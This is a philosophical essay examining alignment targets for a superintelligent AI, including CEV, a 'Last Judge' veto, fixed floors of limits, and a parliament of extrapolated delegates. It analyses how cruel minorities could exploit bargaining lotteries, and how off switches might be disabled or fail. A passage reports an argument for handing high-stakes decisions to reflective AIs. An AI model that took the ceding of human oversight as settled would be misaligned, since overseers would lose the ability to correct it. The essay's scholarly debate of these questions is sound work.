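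People can also be wronged when they are badly placed to complain. A thief who is robbed looks foolish complaining, but a bystander can complain for him. Rawls considered a similar case in *A Theory of Justice*, that of an intolerant sect. He thought the sect would have no right to complain if tolerant people suppressed it, but that they could restrict its freedom only if they had good reason to fear for their own safety or for free institutions. By similar reasoning, the danger to the artificial minds might justify overruling Alice, but her inconsistency alone would not. Even then, the danger would justify overruling her only about how people treat those minds, whereas the fallback might also take away her say on everything else.

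The fallback may not remove the right people. Arbital's 90% want rights for themselves and slavery for artificial minds, but many of them might treat other humans well even with unchecked power. If the "others" they must care about are only humans, their wishes still count, and the fallback allows slavery again. The contributors could reject it, but then nothing runs. If "others" includes artificial minds, the AI discards the slaveowners' wishes, but only because the designers have already decided that artificial minds matter. The designers would also have to decide whether to discard the wishes of people who care about humans but not cows.

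### When the check has the same fault

In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg points out that an off switch might not work, or that reckless people sure of their plan might remove it. Careful people might also disable it after several refusals, if they wrongly concluded it was faulty and feared a rival was about to launch something worse.

In Cederborg's main example, the judge is meant to be an extrapolated version of a man called Steve. The programmers have a mistaken idea of what a human mind is, so the AI extrapolates something slightly different. The resulting mind knows that it did not come from a human, so it feels uncomfortable about vetoing a human project and approves a terrible plan. Steve doesn't object because he doesn't understand the mistake. The AI understands it perfectly but has no reason to object, because its goals come from the definitions it was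 given.

The story is far-fetched, but Arbital's scheme has the same problem. If the same method extrapolates both humanity and the contributors, an error that makes extrapolated people callous will probably make the contributors callous too. A living judge would not have that fault, but would have the prejudices of their own century. Using both kinds of judge would catch more disasters but also block more good futures.

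Cederborg doesn't oppose such checks, but he compares them to seat belts, which become dangerous if a driver believes they protect against everything. In *A short summary of what I have been posting about*, he adds that developers could attach a Last Judge to many different plans for an AI, so the idea does little to help them choose one.

### Limits that no vote can remove

Another approach is to forbid certain results in advance, no matter who votes for them. Yudkowsky's best-known argument against fixed principles is that they leave things out. He says human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and an AI that served only ten of them would sacrifice the rest, for instance by keeping people safe at the cost of their freedom. This is a strong objection to making a short list the AI's whole goal, but a much weaker one to a floor, meaning a few limits that no decision may cross, because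 extrapolated volition would still settle everything else. For example, a ban on torturing artificial minds leaves room for friendship and music without mentioning them.

Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan propose a floor for AI in their 2026 paper *Position*. An AI should try to solve people's real problems competently, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. They write mainly about present-day systems, but they would not let even extrapolated volition override these constraints. Suppose patients take their medicine more reliably when a doctor exaggerates its benefits, and extrapolated humanity approves of such lies. An AI following coherent extrapolated volition would lie. An AI with Kazeev and Phan's floor would not, and if it had no permissible way to help, it would refuse. The floor therefore mainly blocks harmful actions rather than directing the AI toward better ones.

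They argue that people with almost any goals need accurate information, honesty and predictable rules. They reply to the charge that the floor is a product of the Western Enlightenment by saying that every defence comes from some tradition, but each of their standards has a test other than popularity. Accuracy is checked against the facts, honesty against what the system believes, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone. They think views about gender roles, for example, have no such test.

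For the same reason, their floor does little to stop the selfish 80%. A rule allowing everyone to torture the minds they create could be public, predictable and the same for all, and an AI could apply it without lying. Kazeev and Phan accept that AI also needs safety limits on harmful but lawful actions, but their four standards do not supply those limits. A floor that protects the artificial minds has to include the judgment that their suffering matters, and nobody can check that judgment the way they can check a fact.

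Somebody therefore has to make the judgment. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) explains why people who live under such a limit might object. If an assistant refuses to buy meat for its user, the user has to live by a standard that they may reject. A self-driving car with a speed limit slows down without ordering its passenger to do anything. If this is coercion, whoever set the limit is responsible for it, not the machine. The selfish 80% could likewise object that a ban on torture makes them live by a standard they reject. They could even compare themselves to the meat eater, since a vegetarian would say that meat has a victim too.

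But the programmers still influence the outcome if they leave out the floor. Yudkowsky says that either humanity or the programmers must have the power to decide, yet the programmers define "humanity" as the people alive when the AI starts, which is why artificial minds have no vote. Whoever sets that boundary is as responsible for the result as whoever writes a ban. Omitting a needed ban on torture would also be much worse than including an unnecessary one, since the first mistake could condemn any number of minds to agony, while the second would deprive some people of a pleasure. That is a good argument for a short floor against the worst treatment, but a much weaker one for fixing rules about property or marriage, where the judge from 1800 was most likely to be wrong.

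Whoever writes even a short floor must decide whether anyone can amend it. Kazeev and Phan would publish each version with its reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. That process suits products that companies update regularly. If extrapolated humanity could amend a superintelligence's floor by majority vote, the 80% would remove the ban, but if nobody could amend it, any mistake in it would be permanent.

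*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect, after people have aligned and tested them. The testers would face the Last Judge's problem. If an AI came to approve of something they found horrifying, they would have to decide whether the AI had gone wrong or had understood something they had not.

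## A parliament of extrapolated delegates and the power of the cruel

Off switches and floors matter only when extrapolated humanity chooses something terrible. To make that less likely, Arbital suggests that the AI combine people's wishes through a kind of parliament, in which people can concentrate their influence on what matters most to them. In a simple majority vote, a few people who care enormously about animals would lose to many who barely care. The parliament idea comes from work on the problem of a single person who doesn't know which moral theory is true.

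### Delegates inside one head

In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) asks someone unsure which moral theory is right to imagine that each theory sends delegates to a parliament, in proportion to how probable the person thinks the theory is. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Someone who gives egoism a probability of 90% and utilitarianism 10% would live mostly for themselves. But they might donate some of their income to reducing the risk of human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates would give way on other issues in exchange.

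A bare majority that could decide everything would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will settle the vote, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins.

Suppose 51 delegates want plan A and 49 want plan B. Each values their own plan at 10, the other plan at 0 and a compromise at 9. Under majority rule, plan A wins and the 49 get nothing. If the delegates expect a lottery weighted by votes, the 51 expect 5.1 and the 49 expect 4.9, so they all prefer the compromise. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) recommend letting delegates believe in the lottery while the option with the most votes actually wins, because this resists the tyranny of the majority and rewards delegates for finding good compromises. They admit that members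 of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but imaginary delegates can stay unaware of it.

Newberry and Ord's main example is Kira, who is choosing dinner. Her most probable theory, at 40%, counts only human welfare and favours the pork pie she would enjoy most. She gives 30% to a theory that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a rule against ever eating pork. The dish most likely to be permissible is linguine with clams, at 50%. They think her parliament would probably choose lentil curry, which few delegates like best but none strongly opposes.

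The model protects a minority only if the delegates have something to trade. A commenter in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 online discussion, imagines a single choice between two options, A and B. Option A is vastly worse than B under one theory, but a tiny bit better under a slightly more probable one. No compromise is possible, so A wins.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, show that the result of bargaining between moral theories can depend heavily on which decisions they bargain over together. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give money either to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She is torn equally between two theories, one that puts much more weight on where the money goes and one that puts much more weight on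 not killing. If the theories bargain over each decision separately, she tosses a coin twice. If they bargain over both at once, each can determine the decision that matters more to it.

### From theories to people

In the version for CEV, every living person has a delegate who represents their extrapolated volition. According to Arbital, few people would likely gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could give them almost anything else, so even a small group of determined vegans should be able to protect animals without seizing control of the AI.

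But while moral theories often oppose one another, some people want others to suffer. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a donor torn between a theory that favors more births and one that favors fewer. If she spends half her money on fertility treatment and half on contraception, the effects cancel out. Spending it on malaria nets would be better according to both theories. However, neither theory places any value on hurting the other. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* points out that such hostility would be surprising between theories that one person takes seriously, but is guaranteed among billions of people.

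### One sadist and a cake

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed what happens when some people in the parliament are cruel. One reader suggested a smaller version of the problem, in which five people share a cake and one of them is a sadist who would rather spank the other four than eat it. Suppose each of the four values the cake at 1 and a spanking at −5. If they think each of the five votes is equally likely to win, their expected value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. Getting neither cake nor a spanking is worth 0, which is better, so they might let the sadist have all the cake in return for a harmless vote.

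In Cederborg's own example, a tiny number of fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves to suffer as much as possible.

1. The fanatics' delegates will vote for the maximum punishment unless someone offers them a better deal.
2. The other delegates believe that those votes might win. Even a small chance of the maximum punishment is worse for them than the certainty of a lesser one.
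3. The fanatics would also prefer a very likely lesser punishment to a tiny chance of the maximum.
4. Nearly everyone therefore votes for the lesser punishment, and it wins.

"Lesser" here only means much less bad than the worst the AI can imagine. In the example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years.

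Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on Arbital, about seven years after the parliament first appeared there. He supposes that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, hell is worth −100 and nothing at all is worth 0, the lottery gives each of the other 99% an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would rather have nothing, so the 1% can demand all of the future's resources in exchange for doing no harm. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who can't reliably spot this problem, perhaps including himself, is "not reliably smart enough to implement CEV".

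If a fraction p of people are cruel, the lottery is worse than nothing for everyone else when hell is more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as heaven is good. That threshold is 99 if 1% of people are cruel and about a million if one person in a million is, and a superintelligence could probably create a hell bad enough to exceed either.

The lottery that everyone fears never takes place. If the 99% ignored it and voted for heaven, they would win by 99 votes to 1. Instead, they give up the future to avoid a danger that exists only because the designers misled their delegates. Rawls thought that fair bets justify a result only if people actually make them, and nobody makes a bet in this parliament.

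### Threats that people mean

Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail in the parliament, though he had no full definition of it. Suppose Dennis wants the universe for himself and doesn't care whether anyone suffers. If his delegate threatened to vote for hell unless the others made concessions, that would be blackmail, because Dennis doesn't want hell. Under a ban, the delegate would have to vote for what Dennis does want. The others would lose everything if the delegate won the lottery, but with only one vote among billions, his threat would give them almost no reason to concede anything.

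The same ban does nothing about the fanatics, whose delegates vote for hell because it is their first choice and would do so even with nobody to bargain with. Forbidding them to vote for it would mean ignoring what they want, which is a much bigger step than forbidding bluffs.

Defenders of CEV can hope that few people would still want hell after extrapolation. A fanatic who thinks a god commands the punishment might change his mind if he learned that no such god exists. But Cederborg argues that the problem would remain in a group with no religion, because the parliament would still give the most extra influence to whoever was most determined to hurt others.

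### Where should the bargaining start?

Luke and Matthew would both have played every evening if they had failed to agree, so Braithwaite did not have to invent a disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if theories in one person's head failed to agree. Whoever designs the bargain has to choose a disagreement point that gives sensible results. Imaginary delegates in CEV have no obvious disagreement point either, so the designer has to choose one for them too.

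Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version of Nash's rule that gives more weight to more probable theories. With two theories, it picks the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the theories' probabilities, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in Nash's original rule. They warn that a theory with a probability of only 1% can still win outright if failing to agree would be disastrous for the other theory but not for this one.

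The rule can also apply to people, using each group's share of the population instead of a probability. Suppose the cruel 1% value hell for everyone else at 1, having the whole future for their own harmless use at 0.5, and everyone else's heaven at 0. The other 99% value heaven at 1 and hell at −100, as in Yudkowsky's example. The two groups bargain over how much of the future the cruel will get.

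| If they don't agree | Value to the 99% | Value to the cruel | Share the cruel get |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery decides | −0.01 | 0.01 | 3% |
| Each group gets its own worst outcome | −100 | 0 | 100% |
| Nothing happens | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| The majority decides | 1 | 0 | 0% |

With the lottery, the cruel get about 3% of the future under this rule instead of all of it. Yudkowsky's calculation gives the worst deal that the 99% would accept, and how close they come to it depends on the bargaining rule. But the cruel group's share still grows as hell gets worse, to 12% if hell is 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good, and to everything if it is 10,000 times as bad. Weighting the groups by size therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

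The other starting points also have faults. Starting from each group's worst outcome is the worst choice, because it treats hell as what happens unless the cruel agree to something else.

If nothing happens without an agreement, hell is no longer a threat, but anyone can block a deal. Someone who values only other people's suffering gains nothing from a harmless agreement, so no harmless agreement would make everyone better off. "Nothing happens" could also mean that the world carries on as it is now. Then a healthy billionaire can wait for better terms, while someone dying of cancer has to accept almost anything. Rawls objected to this kind of bargaining advantage.

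One proposed fix keeps the lottery but lets delegates vote only for plans that make nobody worse off. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that no such plan exists for billions of people, and that even inaction makes someone worse off. The point about inaction can hold if "worse off" means worse off than today, but not if it means worse off than if the AI did nothing. Under either definition, the rule would stop the AI from doing almost anything useful.

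Majority rule protects the 99% from the cruel 1%, but it lets any 51% do whatever they like to the other 49%. The lottery was meant to prevent this, and it would, because a majority that cared only slightly about persecuting others would back down rather than risk losing the draw. But the lottery protects a minority by making the majority fear what that minority would do if it won, so the minority with the most frightening wishes gets the most protection.

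Dividing resources equally can produce the same net harm. In his note, Yudkowsky supposes that a cruel person can do 100 units of harm with the resources someone else would need to do 1 unit of good. If the cruel 1% spend their share tormenting minds that other people care about, and the rest spend theirs well, the total is again −0.01. Preventing this would take a rule set in advance, such as ELYSIUM's ban on unwanted torture.

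Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining handles one person's moral uncertainty less well than a version of averaging the theories' verdicts, weighted by probability. One reason was that bargaining's advice changes with how a person groups decisions, as it did for Jenny. The later published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), calls the choice between the two methods an open question.

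### A say over wishes about oneself

Cederborg thinks the parliament has a deeper fault than its lottery. It gives Steve, an ordinary person among billions, almost no influence over which wishes about Steve the AI will adopt. Cederborg would therefore filter the wishes before anyone bargains. A wish about Steve would count only if it showed concern for his well-being or he would approve of counting it. The same rule would protect everyone else.

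The filter works well against the fanatics, whose delegates could no longer vote for hell. In the example with the 1%, the worst lottery outcome for the others would then be that the cruel get the whole future for harmless use. The 99% would start from 0.99 instead of −0.01, and the cruel would get exactly 1% of the future.

This filter changes the procedure without forbidding any outcome, and even a painful future is possible for people who approve of it. But the reason for choosing it is a substantive moral principle that other people's ill will should not decide what happens to a person. Cederborg's 2025 article gives an example in which that principle conflicts with what the group wants. Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else wants the AI to change him, they all feel equally strongly, and nobody has any views about autonomy. An AI that does what the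 group wants will change Dave, but one that gives him a real say over wishes about him will leave him alone.

Yudkowsky, who told Christian Rovner not to impose libertarianism on humankind, could make the same objection to the filter. Cederborg answers that humanity has no will until somebody chooses a way to combine people's wishes, so the filter doesn't override anything. He compares a group and its members to a man called Gregg and his cells. If Gregg wants to upload his mind to a computer and leave no living cells behind, an AI can do what he wants and kill every cell. Doing what a group wants can be just as bad for its members. This answers the charge of overriding humanity well, but it doesn't show that the filter is the right rule.

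The filter's two conditions can also conflict. If Dave's neighbours believe that cracking his knuckles will ruin his joints, their wish to change him shows concern for his well-being, so it counts even though he objects. Parents who hit their children for the children's own good could use the same argument. The filter would also ignore some wishes that many people think should count. For example, a woman may want the man who attacked her to go to prison because he deserves it. The filter would count her wish to be safe from him but not her wish to see him punished, because that wish is about him, shows no concern for his well-being, and would not have his approval.

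Deciding which wishes are about someone is harder still. *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* describes how an AI could hurt Steve without affecting anything he does or experiences, by creating minds he cares about and hurting them without telling him. If a fanatic wants this in order to hurt Steve, the wish is clearly about Steve. But a sadist who has never heard of Steve might enjoy the suffering of artificial minds. The filter protects only people whose volitions the AI extrapolates, and these minds don't exist yet, so the sadist's wish would count in full. If 1% of people were such sadists, and everyone else thought this suffering 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the others would start from −0.01 again.

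The filter could instead treat a wish as being about everyone who cares whether it comes true. But then Bob's wish to stop bullfights would be about the people who enjoy them, and their wish for bullfights to continue would be about Bob, so each side could stop the other's wish from counting.

Cederborg says that giving people this kind of influence is necessary for a safe AI but not sufficient. The example of the artificial minds shows why it isn't sufficient. Whether it is necessary is less clear, since a rule against torture would also stop the fanatics and protect minds that have no vote.

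### Do other ways of combining wishes have the same fault?

Cederborg's 2025 article extends the diagnosis to any AI that does what a group wants, including one that adds up people's utilities. Some methods first rescale each person's utilities to the same variance, a measure of how widely the numbers are spread. The rescaling is meant to give everyone an equal say, but it gives great power to a person who will accept only one exact outcome.

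Suppose there are a million options, and each person's ratings are scaled to have a variance of 1. An ordinary person rates about half the options close to the best and half close to the worst, so her best and worst options are about 2 points apart. For a man who accepts exactly one option and considers all the others equally bad, the gap is 1,000 points, so he can outvote almost 500 ordinary people who think his favourite is one of the worst. With more than about 3 × 10²⁰ options, he could outvote all eight billion people on Earth. An AI choosing among all possible futures would have far more options than that.

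Cederborg traces this problem, too, to people's lack of influence over wishes about themselves. That explanation fits the fanatics better than this man, whose power comes from the way the AI rescales people's utilities. He might want every galaxy arranged in one exact pattern without having any wish about anyone, and that wish would pass the filter.

A commenter on the article, Seth Herd, agreed that people should examine such plans well before using them, but thought developers were much more likely to build an AI that follows instructions. Cederborg replied that such an AI could come first. Arbital recommends CEV only for a later AI, after a more limited one has dealt with the immediate danger. Cederborg also thinks people could not safely leave the choice of method to the limited AI, because they would first have to tell it what makes one method better than another.

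Another commenter thought the designers had even more influence than Baum did, calling the society whose wishes they combine "just a society of you". Cederborg replied that the proposals he criticises would in fact let a group decide. The parliament shows this, because Yudkowsky wanted it to protect minorities such as vegans, but by his own calculation it could have given control of the future to people who wanted to torture him.
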